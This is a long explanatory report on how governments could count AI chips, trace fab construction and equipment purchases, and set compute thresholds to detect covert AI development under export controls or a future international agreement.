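# Tracking chip stockpiles and chip factories to detect covert AI development

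## Why chips are tracked, and what a hidden AI project needs

Chip tracking means finding out how many AI chips exist, who owns them, where they are and what they run. An AI chip is a processor built for matrix arithmetic, which multiplies and adds large tables of numbers and makes up most of the work in training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. Developers train the most capable models on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, linked together for months, so anyone building such a model in secret would first need the chips. The United States already tracks AI chips across borders to enforce its export controls. Researchers have proposed similar tracking to check whether countries comply with a future international agreement on AI.

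Analysts count computing work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. They describe a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by the FLOP it can do per second. Because chips differ in speed, they add up mixed stocks in H100-equivalents (H100e), one of which is the capacity of a single H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The size of a run is then

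number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

so 10,000 H100s that run for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. With 1,000 chips the same run would take two and a half years. A count of someone's chips therefore puts a ceiling on what they can train by a given date. Many proposed rules on AI rest on that ceiling: they set a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a rule applies or a violation becomes possible.

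### From design to data centre

Nvidia, which has long had the largest share of the AI chip market, designs the H100 in California. AMD, Amazon and Google also design AI chips, as does Huawei in China. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the H100's design files to TSMC in Taiwan, whose fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers) build up the circuits layer by layer over roughly three months. The finest layers need lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). TSMC then cuts each wafer into dies, single pieces of processed silicon. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so a wafer holds only about sixty. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is called the yield, a term engineers also use for finished packages.

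An AI chip's processor die needs fast memory beside it. The H100 uses five stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which companies other than TSMC make in separate fabs. TSMC joins the processor and memory into one chip in a step called advanced packaging. Its process, CoWoS, mounts the die and the stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them.

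Few firms can carry out the key steps in making AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of EUV machines, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of HBM, and no other firm matches TSMC's advanced packaging in scale or yield. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new AI chip, and that if this failed, governments could stop production because so few plants would have to close.

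After packaging, more companies handle the chips. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount them in servers, typically eight H100s to a machine. The largest cloud companies buy in bulk for their own data centres. Smaller buyers go through server brands, distributors and resellers, any of whom may sell to someone who resells the chips again. Most smuggling happens at this end of the supply chain.

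China has a second chip supply chain that is partly separate. Huawei designs its Ascend chips, and the Chinese company SMIC makes them on older lithography machines because export controls keep EUV equipment out of the country. Defending American chip policy, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Chinese are "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). For tracking, the separation matters at least as much as the lag, because chips that never pass through TSMC don't appear in its records. Outsiders have to estimate how many of these chips exist or persuade Beijing to open the factories to inspection.

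### Why chips, and not algorithms, data or people

An AI project also needs algorithms, training data and researchers, all of which are harder to track than hardware. A researcher can copy an algorithm, carry it across a border in her head, or work it out again from published papers. Training data is just as easy to copy, and much of it comes from the public web. Researchers are visible, but an outsider who knows where one works learns little about what she is working on. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Two of these include monitoring researchers' employment, as a clue to where hidden computing might be.

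A chip is in one place at a time, and two projects that share it each get only part of its capacity. It can carry a serial number, and it draws electricity and gives off heat while it runs. A project that loses its chips cannot download replacements. But a count of chips does not measure how well people use them. Algorithmic progress lowers the computing needed for a given capability, so a hidden stock too small to worry about this year may be enough for a violation later.

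A tracker could also look for data centres, which are far bigger than chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking both but expect tracking chips to be more useful. Distributed training lets many separate sites work as one, so there may be no single large building to find, and secret data centres may be hard to spot anyway. The chip supply chain is narrow, and chips are more directly tied to the activity that a rule would restrict. They propose establishing where the chips are at some starting point, through declarations and inspections or by watching the fabs, and then keeping track of them.

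### How a hidden project could get its chips

A covert AI project can make secret chips, get them from somebody else, or not declare chips it already owns. It might instead misuse chips it has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into tracking new chips, finding existing hidden ones, and checking how monitored chips are used. The table matches the project's options to those tasks.

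| What the project does | Task for the tracker | What success requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes chips in secret | Track new chips | All new chips that could contribute to a violation go to monitored sites |
| Buys, smuggles or steals chips made elsewhere | Track new chips; search for existing ones once the trail is lost | No chip disappears between factory and monitored site, or the search finds it |
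| Leaves chips it owns out of its declaration | Find existing hidden chips | No stock large enough for a violation stays unknown |
| Runs forbidden work on declared chips | Check the use of monitored chips | No monitored site breaks the rules |

Making chips in secret is the hardest of these today. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build covertly, and they expect this to hold for some years. If the compute threshold fell far enough, a smaller, cruder fab might be enough, but they argue that even this would be easier to find than a hidden data centre big enough to matter at the same threshold. Their argument concerns secret factories. A state that already has fabs could instead make undeclared wafers at a known one, so a tracker would have to measure the plant's output as well as know its location.

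Getting chips from outside usually means diversion, which is moving them without permission from their stated buyer or location to another. To counter this, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors log every chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, with a presumption against any transfer outside the monitored system. Renting is harder to classify because no hardware moves, and a customer can use chips over the internet in a country where those chips are legal. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey, one restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement, which they count as control of new supply, and two others require cloud companies to check who their customers are, which they count as control of use.

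When an agreement takes effect, each party would report the chips it owns, and could hold some back. The reported chips would form its declared stock. Chips that nobody has declared or located are the hidden stock. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under monitoring through declarations, and they consider the search for the rest to be the part of the scheme that fails first as thresholds fall. The search is harder than the other tasks, which start from chips already known to exist, because it has to find unreported facilities, and smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings. They add that if tracking of new chips works, the search is necessary only once, at the start. That is right as long as chips also cannot leave monitored sites undetected afterwards.

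If a project misuses declared chips, counting chips won't reveal it, because none are missing. Inspectors would need evidence of what the chips are computing, which could come from cameras, power and network measurements, or rerunning the declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is manageable even at low thresholds, because in the worst case inspectors can cut the power.

Two tools recur in these plans. A chip registry is a record of each chip's identity, owner and location, updated whenever someone moves, sells or destroys the chip. Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, the chip proves its position by how fast it answers servers at known locations. A lower-technology alternative is for inspectors to visit, count the chips and leave cameras behind. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals,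 of which seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track production, but only three provide for inspections of fabs and two for detecting illegal trade in chips. Because a registry covers only the chips that someone enters in it, these proposals give too little priority to inspections and detecting illegal trade if the main concern is a hidden project.

### Export controls and international agreements

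Routine chip tracking happens because of export controls. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, decides which chips need a licence for which destinations. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence, and that they have ordered few of them.

In November 2026 BIS (2026) extended the controls to remote use of chips in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers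 it handles, and 12 million units is roughly 760 H100s. A data centre that already has such chips and later takes on such customers must also ask for authorisation. Exporters must obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and must treat a refusal to supply these records as a warning sign.

The same rule tightens the duties of fabs and packaging firms. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the licence requirements to the risk of diversion.

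Verifying an international agreement would differ from enforcing export controls. Scher and Thiergart define a verification mechanism as any procedure or device that makes one side more confident that the other is complying, usually because it would expose a violation. An export-control officer checks whether a particular chip, made with American technology, reached a prohibited buyer. That buyer has made no agreement and doesn't have to give the officer access. An inspector under an agreement would check whether a country's entire stock of chips, whoever made them, matches its declaration, and the United States would have to open its own data centres to the same check. The likely violator would also be a government with its own intelligence service, rather than a trader with a shell company. Scher and Thiergart have such a government in mind, and they say most of the mechanisms they describe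 need years of research first, although physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them.

Export controls affect what an agreement would later have to verify. Scher and Thiergart point out that the controls concentrate chips in a few countries, which reduces the number of governments that must take part. They add that strong controls, together with very good security around trained models, might make an agreement unnecessary for a while. But a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to build its own supply chain, which foreign records would not cover. President Trump said in November that if America does not sell China chips, the Chinese will make them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

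### Where US-China talks stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have announced no arrangement for counting or inspecting chips. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the two governments set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was due in November. The official summary, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, and does not mention chips. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, gives the same timetable from the White House.

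Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The Standard's *US warns recent Beijing rules make China 'riskier' for firms* (2026) says the two presidents are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

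Outside observers doubt that a binding agreement is close. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay on slowing the AI race, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of development and proposes an international standards body as a nearer goal. Chatham House calls enforceable agreements politically untenable for now for both the United States and China, because Washington prefers to shield its industry from regulation and Beijing cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. China's objection applies most to checks of what chips are running. Inspectors can count chips or audit a fab's output without seeing a model, though they would still need access to the site.

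## Deciding which chips to count and how small a hidden stock matters

Before inspectors can count chips, the parties to an agreement have to decide which chips to count and how many could go missing without making a violation possible. Both decisions depend on how much computing the agreement forbids, and the existing proposals differ on that amount by a factor of a thousand.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit on training. The lowest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. Ananthi Al Ramiah and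 colleagues would ban runs above 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both set the ban at 10^27 and require licences from 10^25.

Some compute thresholds are already law, though they trigger duties rather than bans. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency duties above 10^26 (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Fixed thresholds like these become outdated quickly because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

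MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose it because it is below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous with current algorithms and leaves some margin for algorithms to improve. They acknowledge that nobody knows what scale is dangerous and call their numbers guesses. Total FLOP is also an imperfect guide to capability. For example, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it focused on additional training of a smaller model.

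### From a training limit to a number of chips

An H100 is rated at 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved), 10,000 H100s do about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and 16 do about 2 × 10^23 in a year. The smallest stock that could reach each limit in a given time is the limit divided by the FLOP one chip does in that time.

| Training limit (FLOP) | Where it appears | H100e needed for 100 days | For one year | For 740 days |
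| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | Ban in Scher and colleagues | 290 | 80 | 40 |
| 10^25 | Ban in Al Ramiah and colleagues; duties in the EU AI Act | 2,900 | 800 | 400 |
| 10^26 | Duties in California's SB 53 | 29,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 10^27 | Ban in Miotti and colleagues and in Aguirre | 290,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Nobody would choose a 740-day run today, because a competitor who started later with better chips, better methods and more money would finish first. Rahman calculates the longest run worth attempting as T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where the three terms are the yearly growth rates, as natural logarithms, of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. He calculates that it would rise to 740 days under an agreement that slowed all three. Slowing growth therefore makes smaller hidden stocks dangerous, because a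 cheat loses less by training for longer on fewer chips. But a longer run also gives informants and inspectors more time to expose it.

The stocks in the table could still be too large. H100s run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50 per cent utilisation. Those assumptions would reduce every stock by a factor of 2.5.

The lower the compute limit, the more accurate the count has to be. If a country owns a million H100e and inspectors account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 10,000 could do about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is about an eighth of Aguirre's limit of 10^27, twelve times Al Ramiah's limit and more than a hundred times MIRI's limit of 10^24. Under Aguirre's limit, inspectors can lose track of thousands of chips, and satellites could probably find a single site with enough of them to exceed the limit. Under MIRI's, even ten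 missing eight-chip servers are too many.

Miotti and Aguirre also propose capping processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second respectively, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100e. Inspectors can work out a cluster's speed from its hardware, without knowing how long it has been running. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster would take almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP at Miotti's cap and under ten months at Aguirre's, so Miotti's cap does much to enforce the ban.

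A hidden project might build on an existing model instead of training one from scratch, since developers have published the weights of many strong models and nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement. Eight H100s would reach that limit in a year.

### The covered cluster

MIRI's draft treaty would require governments to put every "covered chip cluster" in a declared site open to monitoring, but not to register every chip. The original version defined a covered cluster as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over any network. Three standard H100 servers in one building would qualify. The US executive order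 in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required reports only on clusters above 10^20 operations per second, a threshold more than 6,000 times as high.

The 16-chip threshold is a compromise. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which supervision starts, and two years to reach 10^24, the level that is banned. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would own that many. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect real difficulty finding those below 100. They still say the threshold might have to drop to 8 chips.

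The threshold works better for the limit on new models than for the limit on further training of existing ones. On the same assumptions, an unregistered set of 16 H100s would pass the limit for existing models, 10^23 FLOP, in 73 days. The draft forbids this, but inspectors would not be there to detect it.

### Training spread over many small sites

In ordinary training, each chip processes part of the data and all the chips exchange corrections to the model after every step. This requires links thousands of times faster than a home internet connection, which is why developers put their chips in one place. Low-communication methods, of which DiLoCo is the best known, give each site its own copy of the model to train alone for many steps. The sites then average their changes and continue training. Compressing the changes cuts the traffic further.

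The draft treaty already prohibited small clusters from training together, because chips on the same job count as one cluster. But a violation would be hard to prove. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that an owner whose site was discovered could deny doing anything forbidden.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how much training such a network could do with ordinary internet connections, at most 16 H100e per site and up to two years. He found that a well-funded developer could pass 10^24 FLOP with a couple of million dollars of hardware. Reaching 10^26 would take billions of dollars and thousands of sites, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one from a centralised run a fifth of the size. Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold is too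 broad, because his scenarios stop at a tenth of the limit that Miotti and Aguirre propose.

Rahman's evidence is also much stronger for smaller training runs. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's limit. The simulator's main efficiency terms come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so its estimates for runs near 10^26 FLOP are a long extrapolation, as he acknowledges.

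In April 2026 MIRI amended the definition to cover any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in speed or in memory (1,280 GB). Memory matters because each site normally has to hold a whole copy of the model it is training. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the old limit while holding a much larger model than 16 H100s could. Nvidia's GH200, for example, is about as fast as an H100 but has up to 144 GB of memory. Before the amendment it took 17 of them to make a covered cluster, and now it takes nine. Under the new limit, an evader can either train a smaller model on far more data than suits its size, which wastes computing, or split each copy across several sites, which makes the training less accurate and requires more sites.

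MIRI's announcement says the amendment nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and multiplies the number of sites by five. Rahman's full paper, published a month later, keeps the factor of five but puts the extra cost at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The announcement also says the change closes the loophole, whereas Rahman says only that it makes evasion more expensive and complicated. The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost. A government could pay 50 per cent more, but every site needs people to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them might reveal the project.

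*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that governing AI is unrealistic because AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling the whole infrastructure. The same paper warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade. That would be a serious problem for a search that looks for large buildings, but less so for a count of chips, because a training run spread across many sites wastes computing and so needs more chips in total. A tracker should therefore focus on the total size of the hidden stock, however its owner divides it up.

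### CPUs and gaming cards

Central processing units (CPUs), which run ordinary software, and the graphics cards in gaming PCs can also train AI models, but more slowly. Koopmanschap and Barten leave both out of their analysis. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear boundary separates AI chips from others, and their definition of an AI chip includes hardware built for other uses that an owner can effectively repurpose.

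Intel's recent server CPUs have built-in units for matrix arithmetic. *CoX-MoE* (2026) puts the peak speed of one such CPU at about 144 TFLOP per second (one TFLOP is 10^12 FLOP), compared with 18 without those units. Measured speeds are far lower: *DualPace* (2026) cites 20 TFLOP per second for that generation and 40 for a newer one. At the measured speeds, it takes 25 to 50 CPUs to match the peak speed of one H100, or 10 to 20 to match the 40 per cent of peak that an H100 achieves in training. A year-long run of 10^24 FLOP would then take about 800 to 1,600 CPUs instead of 80 H100s, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would take around a million CPUs.

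These are minimums, since they assume that the CPUs keep up their measured speed while exchanging data. The CPUs would also use several times as much electricity as AI chips for the same work. At limits of 10^26 or 10^27, leaving CPUs out is clearly right. At 10^24 it is less safe, because a large company could buy a thousand server CPUs without attracting attention. For now, a covert project would find 80 AI chips much easier to get and use, but that might change if tracking of AI chips worked well.

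Gaming cards are a closer substitute. Nvidia rates its RTX 4090 at about 165 TFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a sixth of the H100's rate, so about 500 of them could in theory complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in a year. In practice they would fall short, because they have no HBM and no fast links to one another. CPUs are slower still. In the *DualPace* tests of typical language-model operations, a modest server CPU using its matrix units was roughly ten times slower than an RTX 4090, and without those units it could be nearly a hundred times slower.

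Gamers own millions of these cards, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor home computers even if it were possible. A threshold on clusters avoids most of this problem because it can cover a warehouse full of cards and leave individuals alone. But the amended memory rule is ambiguous. The treaty text refers to accelerator memory, while MIRI's announcement refers to high-bandwidth memory. If ordinary graphics memory counts, 54 RTX 4090s with 24 GB each make a covered cluster. Rahman assumes it doesn't count, in which case the number is nearly a hundred.

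CPU orders could in principle help find hidden AI chips, because AI servers need host CPUs to manage their work. A buyer with many server CPUs and few declared AI chips might deserve a closer look. According to Fortune (2026), Intel's finance chief, Dave Zinsner, puts the usual ratio at seven or eight GPUs per CPU for training and three or four for running finished models. At the training ratio, a hidden cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need only about 1,300 host CPUs.

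An order this small is easy to miss among ordinary CPU purchases, which are growing. AI agents, which carry out long tasks using other software, need CPU time of their own. In April 2026, Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that customers were installing more CPUs per accelerator than before and that demand exceeded supply. By July, Intel's *Q22026 Earnings Call* (2026) had linked faster growth in server CPUs to agents. Intel has since moved factory capacity from PC processors to data-centre ones. Business Today's *Intel is diverting chip making capacity to meet AI demand* quotes a forecast that data-centre CPU revenue will grow about sevenfold between 2025 and 2031.

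Large Chinese CPU orders also have an ordinary explanation. Hsiao (2026), in *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity*, reports that the CPU shortage is pushing Chinese cloud and internet companies into long-term supply commitments. Some AI servers also use Nvidia's own CPUs, which do not appear in Intel's or AMD's order books. CPU sales are therefore close to useless for estimating a country's stock of AI chips, but they could still help at a single site. If a company declares a web-hosting centre and its CPUs arrive in servers with slots for eight GPUs, an inspector can ask why the centre needs those servers.

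### How better algorithms shrink the quantity that matters

Developers keep learning to reach the same capability with less computing. If the computing required falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes N chips today will take N/g^t chips after t years, for a run of the same length.

Estimates of g vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the best-known one, which is based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which makes g a little under 3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates g at 16 to 60, using the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing between 2023 and 2025. It forecasts 20 for the following year,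 with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives a best guess of 10, with an interval of 2 to 50.

Even the low end of these ranges matters to a tracker. A capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would take 800 H100e running for a year. Two years from now, a covert project could reach it in the same time with 200 H100e if g is 2, about 90 if g is 3, and 8 if g is 10.

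A hidden project might not benefit from all of this progress. Ho thinks much of the recent gain comes from better training data, including text produced by stronger models, so a project cut off from such models would improve more slowly. Existing models with published weights would partly make up for this.

The gains from algorithmic progress may also depend on the scale of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a couple of changes that help large runs far more than small ones. It estimates that a decade of progress could be worth only a factor of 20 at 10^16 FLOP, compared with 22,000 in the usual estimate. But an H100 does 10^16 FLOP in under half a minute, so this result has little bearing on a project with dozens of chips and a year to run them. Ho calculates that the same study implies a g of 2.23 at 10^23 FLOP,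 a figure that relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

An agreement could respond by lowering its limits. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change the training thresholds and the cluster size immediately in an emergency, but keeping the changes beyond thirty days would require approval from the United States and China. The limits cannot keep falling for long, though. If g is 3, a capability that takes 16 H100s today will take less than one in under three years, and inspectors would have to start checking home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into AI algorithms too, which is much more intrusive than counting hardware. Rahman assumes that such restrictions would only partly work, with software still improving by 50 per cent a year. At that rate, the requirement would take about seven years to fall from 16 H100s to one.

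## Identifying firms that build chip factories

A project that cannot buy enough AI chips unnoticed might try to make them. It would need its own fab, HBM plant and packaging plant, or hidden capacity inside existing plants. Most public evidence on how outsiders find such plants comes from China. Journalists, trade groups and American officials have spent years working out which factories there serve Huawei. The buildings were in plain view, but Huawei allegedly hid its control of them, and some of the owners allegedly lied about what the plants would make. An analyst therefore often starts with a visible plant and has to find out who runs it and what it is for.

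### Records that come before the building

A new plant needs a legal owner, so its first public record is often a company registration. In China, the registration lists the founding date, capital and shareholders, and it is most useful when the same shareholder appears behind several firms. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a Reuters report from July 2026, names Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group as the builder of a new Chinese lithography machine. Two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in August 2023 with capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It has no website, and it shares an address with Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up with ties to Huawei. The registration had been on file for almost three years, but Reuters needed a source to explain what the company did. Chinese cities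 invest in many chip firms, most of which make ordinary chips and some of which fail before making any, so a large state investment is little more than a reason to look closer.

Land purchases and permits follow, usually a year or more before the machines arrive. A permit can reveal more than a registration because regulators ask which gases and acids a plant will use, how much waste water it will discharge and sometimes how many wafers it will make. But factories for displays, solar cells and power electronics use many of the same chemicals, and a state can exempt a secret project from publishing anything. A firm that converts an existing fab from car chips to AI processors leaves even less evidence. It needs no new land and perhaps no new building, so the first signs are its hiring and equipment purchases.

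Firms start hiring while the plant is still being built, because engineers have to choose and install the equipment. The engineers' previous jobs can suggest what the plant is for. A firm that hires someone who ran memory stacking at SK Hynix, for example, probably doesn't plan to make sensors. But such hiring can be innocent, since universities, toolmakers and ordinary fabs compete for the same people.

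China's project to build an EUV machine shows how far a state can suppress this signal. According to Daily Sabah's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), which carries a Reuters investigation, the project recruited former ASML engineers, gave them identity cards in false names and told them to use those names at work. Some evidence still got out. Two ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since 2020. A team under Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and a state optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. This evidence pointed to serious research, but outsiders could not tell from it whether anyone had a working machine.

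### Following the machines

Equipment orders are the best early signal. An advanced chip factory needs hundreds of machines, only a few firms make the ones that are hardest to build, and buyers usually place orders many months before production starts.

Lithography is the most concentrated part of the market. Besides its EUV monopoly, ASML makes nearly all the immersion machines, the most advanced of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) type. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) cites an estimate that ASML has 98.7 per cent of the immersion market. Immersion machines print through a film of water, which lets them draw finer lines. They can print features for 28 nm chips in one exposure and for 7 nm chips by exposing the same layer several times. These figures are the industry's names for generations of process technology, and lower numbers are newer. TSMC introduced 7 nm in 2018. Applied Materials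 and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in machines that deposit and etch material, and KLA, also American, leads in inspection.

These suppliers know who bought each machine and where they installed it. Listed companies publish their sales by country, and customs agencies publish imports by type of goods. From these figures, an outside analyst can see that a country is buying far more etching machines than before, but normally can't tell which fab is getting them.

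In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) used this kind of evidence and company records to estimate that fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024. The network had spent almost nothing in 2022, and this estimate made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The estimate is rough. Patel and colleagues put the rise over 2023 at 27 per cent, which implies about $13 billion for the two years, whereas a later report from the same research firm, SemiAnalysis, puts Huawei's purchases at "over $9B". Even if the true figure were half the estimate, a programme of that size would be hard to overlook.

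Small purchases, or purchases under a false description, are harder to interpret. The United States bars the export of some machines to China but restricts many others only for certain buyers or for advanced production. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how two companies, SiEn and Pensun, got around the narrower restrictions. They told American suppliers that they would only make chips less advanced than 14 nm, and denied any link to Huawei. They then bought more machines than they needed. According to unnamed industry sources, SMIC negotiated to buy the surplus in late 2024, and by early 2025 the machines were at its 7 nm fab in Shanghai, either installed or waiting for installation. Customs did not record this transfer because it took place within China.

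Patel and colleagues identified other ways around the rules. A buyer can have machines delivered to a warehouse and decide later where to install them. American firms also ship from factories in Malaysia and Singapore, so those sales don't appear in American export records. A bridge with an automatic track that can carry wafers connects two SMIC fabs. One is on the Entity List, the US register of organisations that American firms need a licence to supply, while the other can import freely. Patel and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable, though they don't prove that restricted work crosses the bridge. A tracker should likewise count the machines in the country as a whole and treat each machine's stated address as provisional.

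Firms may also order equipment to stockpile it before the next export control, rather than because they plan to build a factory. One of CSIS's sources described the purchasing strategy as "buy everything you can, while you can". The number of lithography machines a firm has is also a poor guide to how much other equipment it has. In December 2024, SMIC had enough immersion machines for 85,000 advanced wafers a month, but its 7 nm output was only about 20,000, largely because it was short of American machines for etching, deposition and inspection.

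Under an agreement, suppliers could open their records to inspectors. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes watching for new fabs while controlling access to critical equipment and materials such as silicon wafers. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking equipment alongside chips as compute thresholds fall. A register of machines would be fairly cheap because there are far fewer machines than chips and suppliers already keep most of the data.

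### From building site to working plant

Commercial satellite images can show a large new chip factory a year or more before it starts production. Such a factory typically has a wide, windowless hall, a separate utilities building, gas tanks, a water-treatment plant and its own electrical substation. Display and solar-cell factories look similar, and the images cannot show which machines are inside or whether a firm is fitting out an existing hall.

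The other two kinds of plant, HBM fabs and packaging plants, are harder to recognise. HBM begins as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, so an HBM maker's fab looks like any other memory fab. It differs in having machines that etch vertical connections through the dies and bond the dies into stacks. Packaging plants are smaller, have less demanding cleanrooms and resemble the many Chinese factories that package ordinary chips. An analyst would learn more about both kinds of plant from purchases of bonding equipment than from pictures.

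A new fab needs power, water and gas connections, which utilities have to build before it opens. A gas company may also build a nitrogen plant next door. Heavy use starts only once the cleanroom is running. Koopmanschap and Barten list fabs alongside smelters, paper mills and chemical works as sites that draw steady power day and night, so a fab is hard to identify from its electricity use. Foreign analysts also rarely have meter readings. Electricity data are more useful for confirming that a known fab has shut down, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes, although a paused fab still uses power to keep its cleanroom clean.

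Spare parts and service visits are the last signs to appear, but they show that a particular machine is in use. Lithography machines need regular adjustment and replacement parts, often from the supplier's engineers, who see where the machine is and roughly how heavily it is used. Patel and colleagues believe that if the United States cut off all sales and service containing any American technology, existing Chinese fabs would be severely handicapped or unusable within six months. They may underestimate Chinese repair skills. SMIC has kept its 7 nm line running despite a ban on American servicing, though suppliers in allied countries have had more freedom to help.

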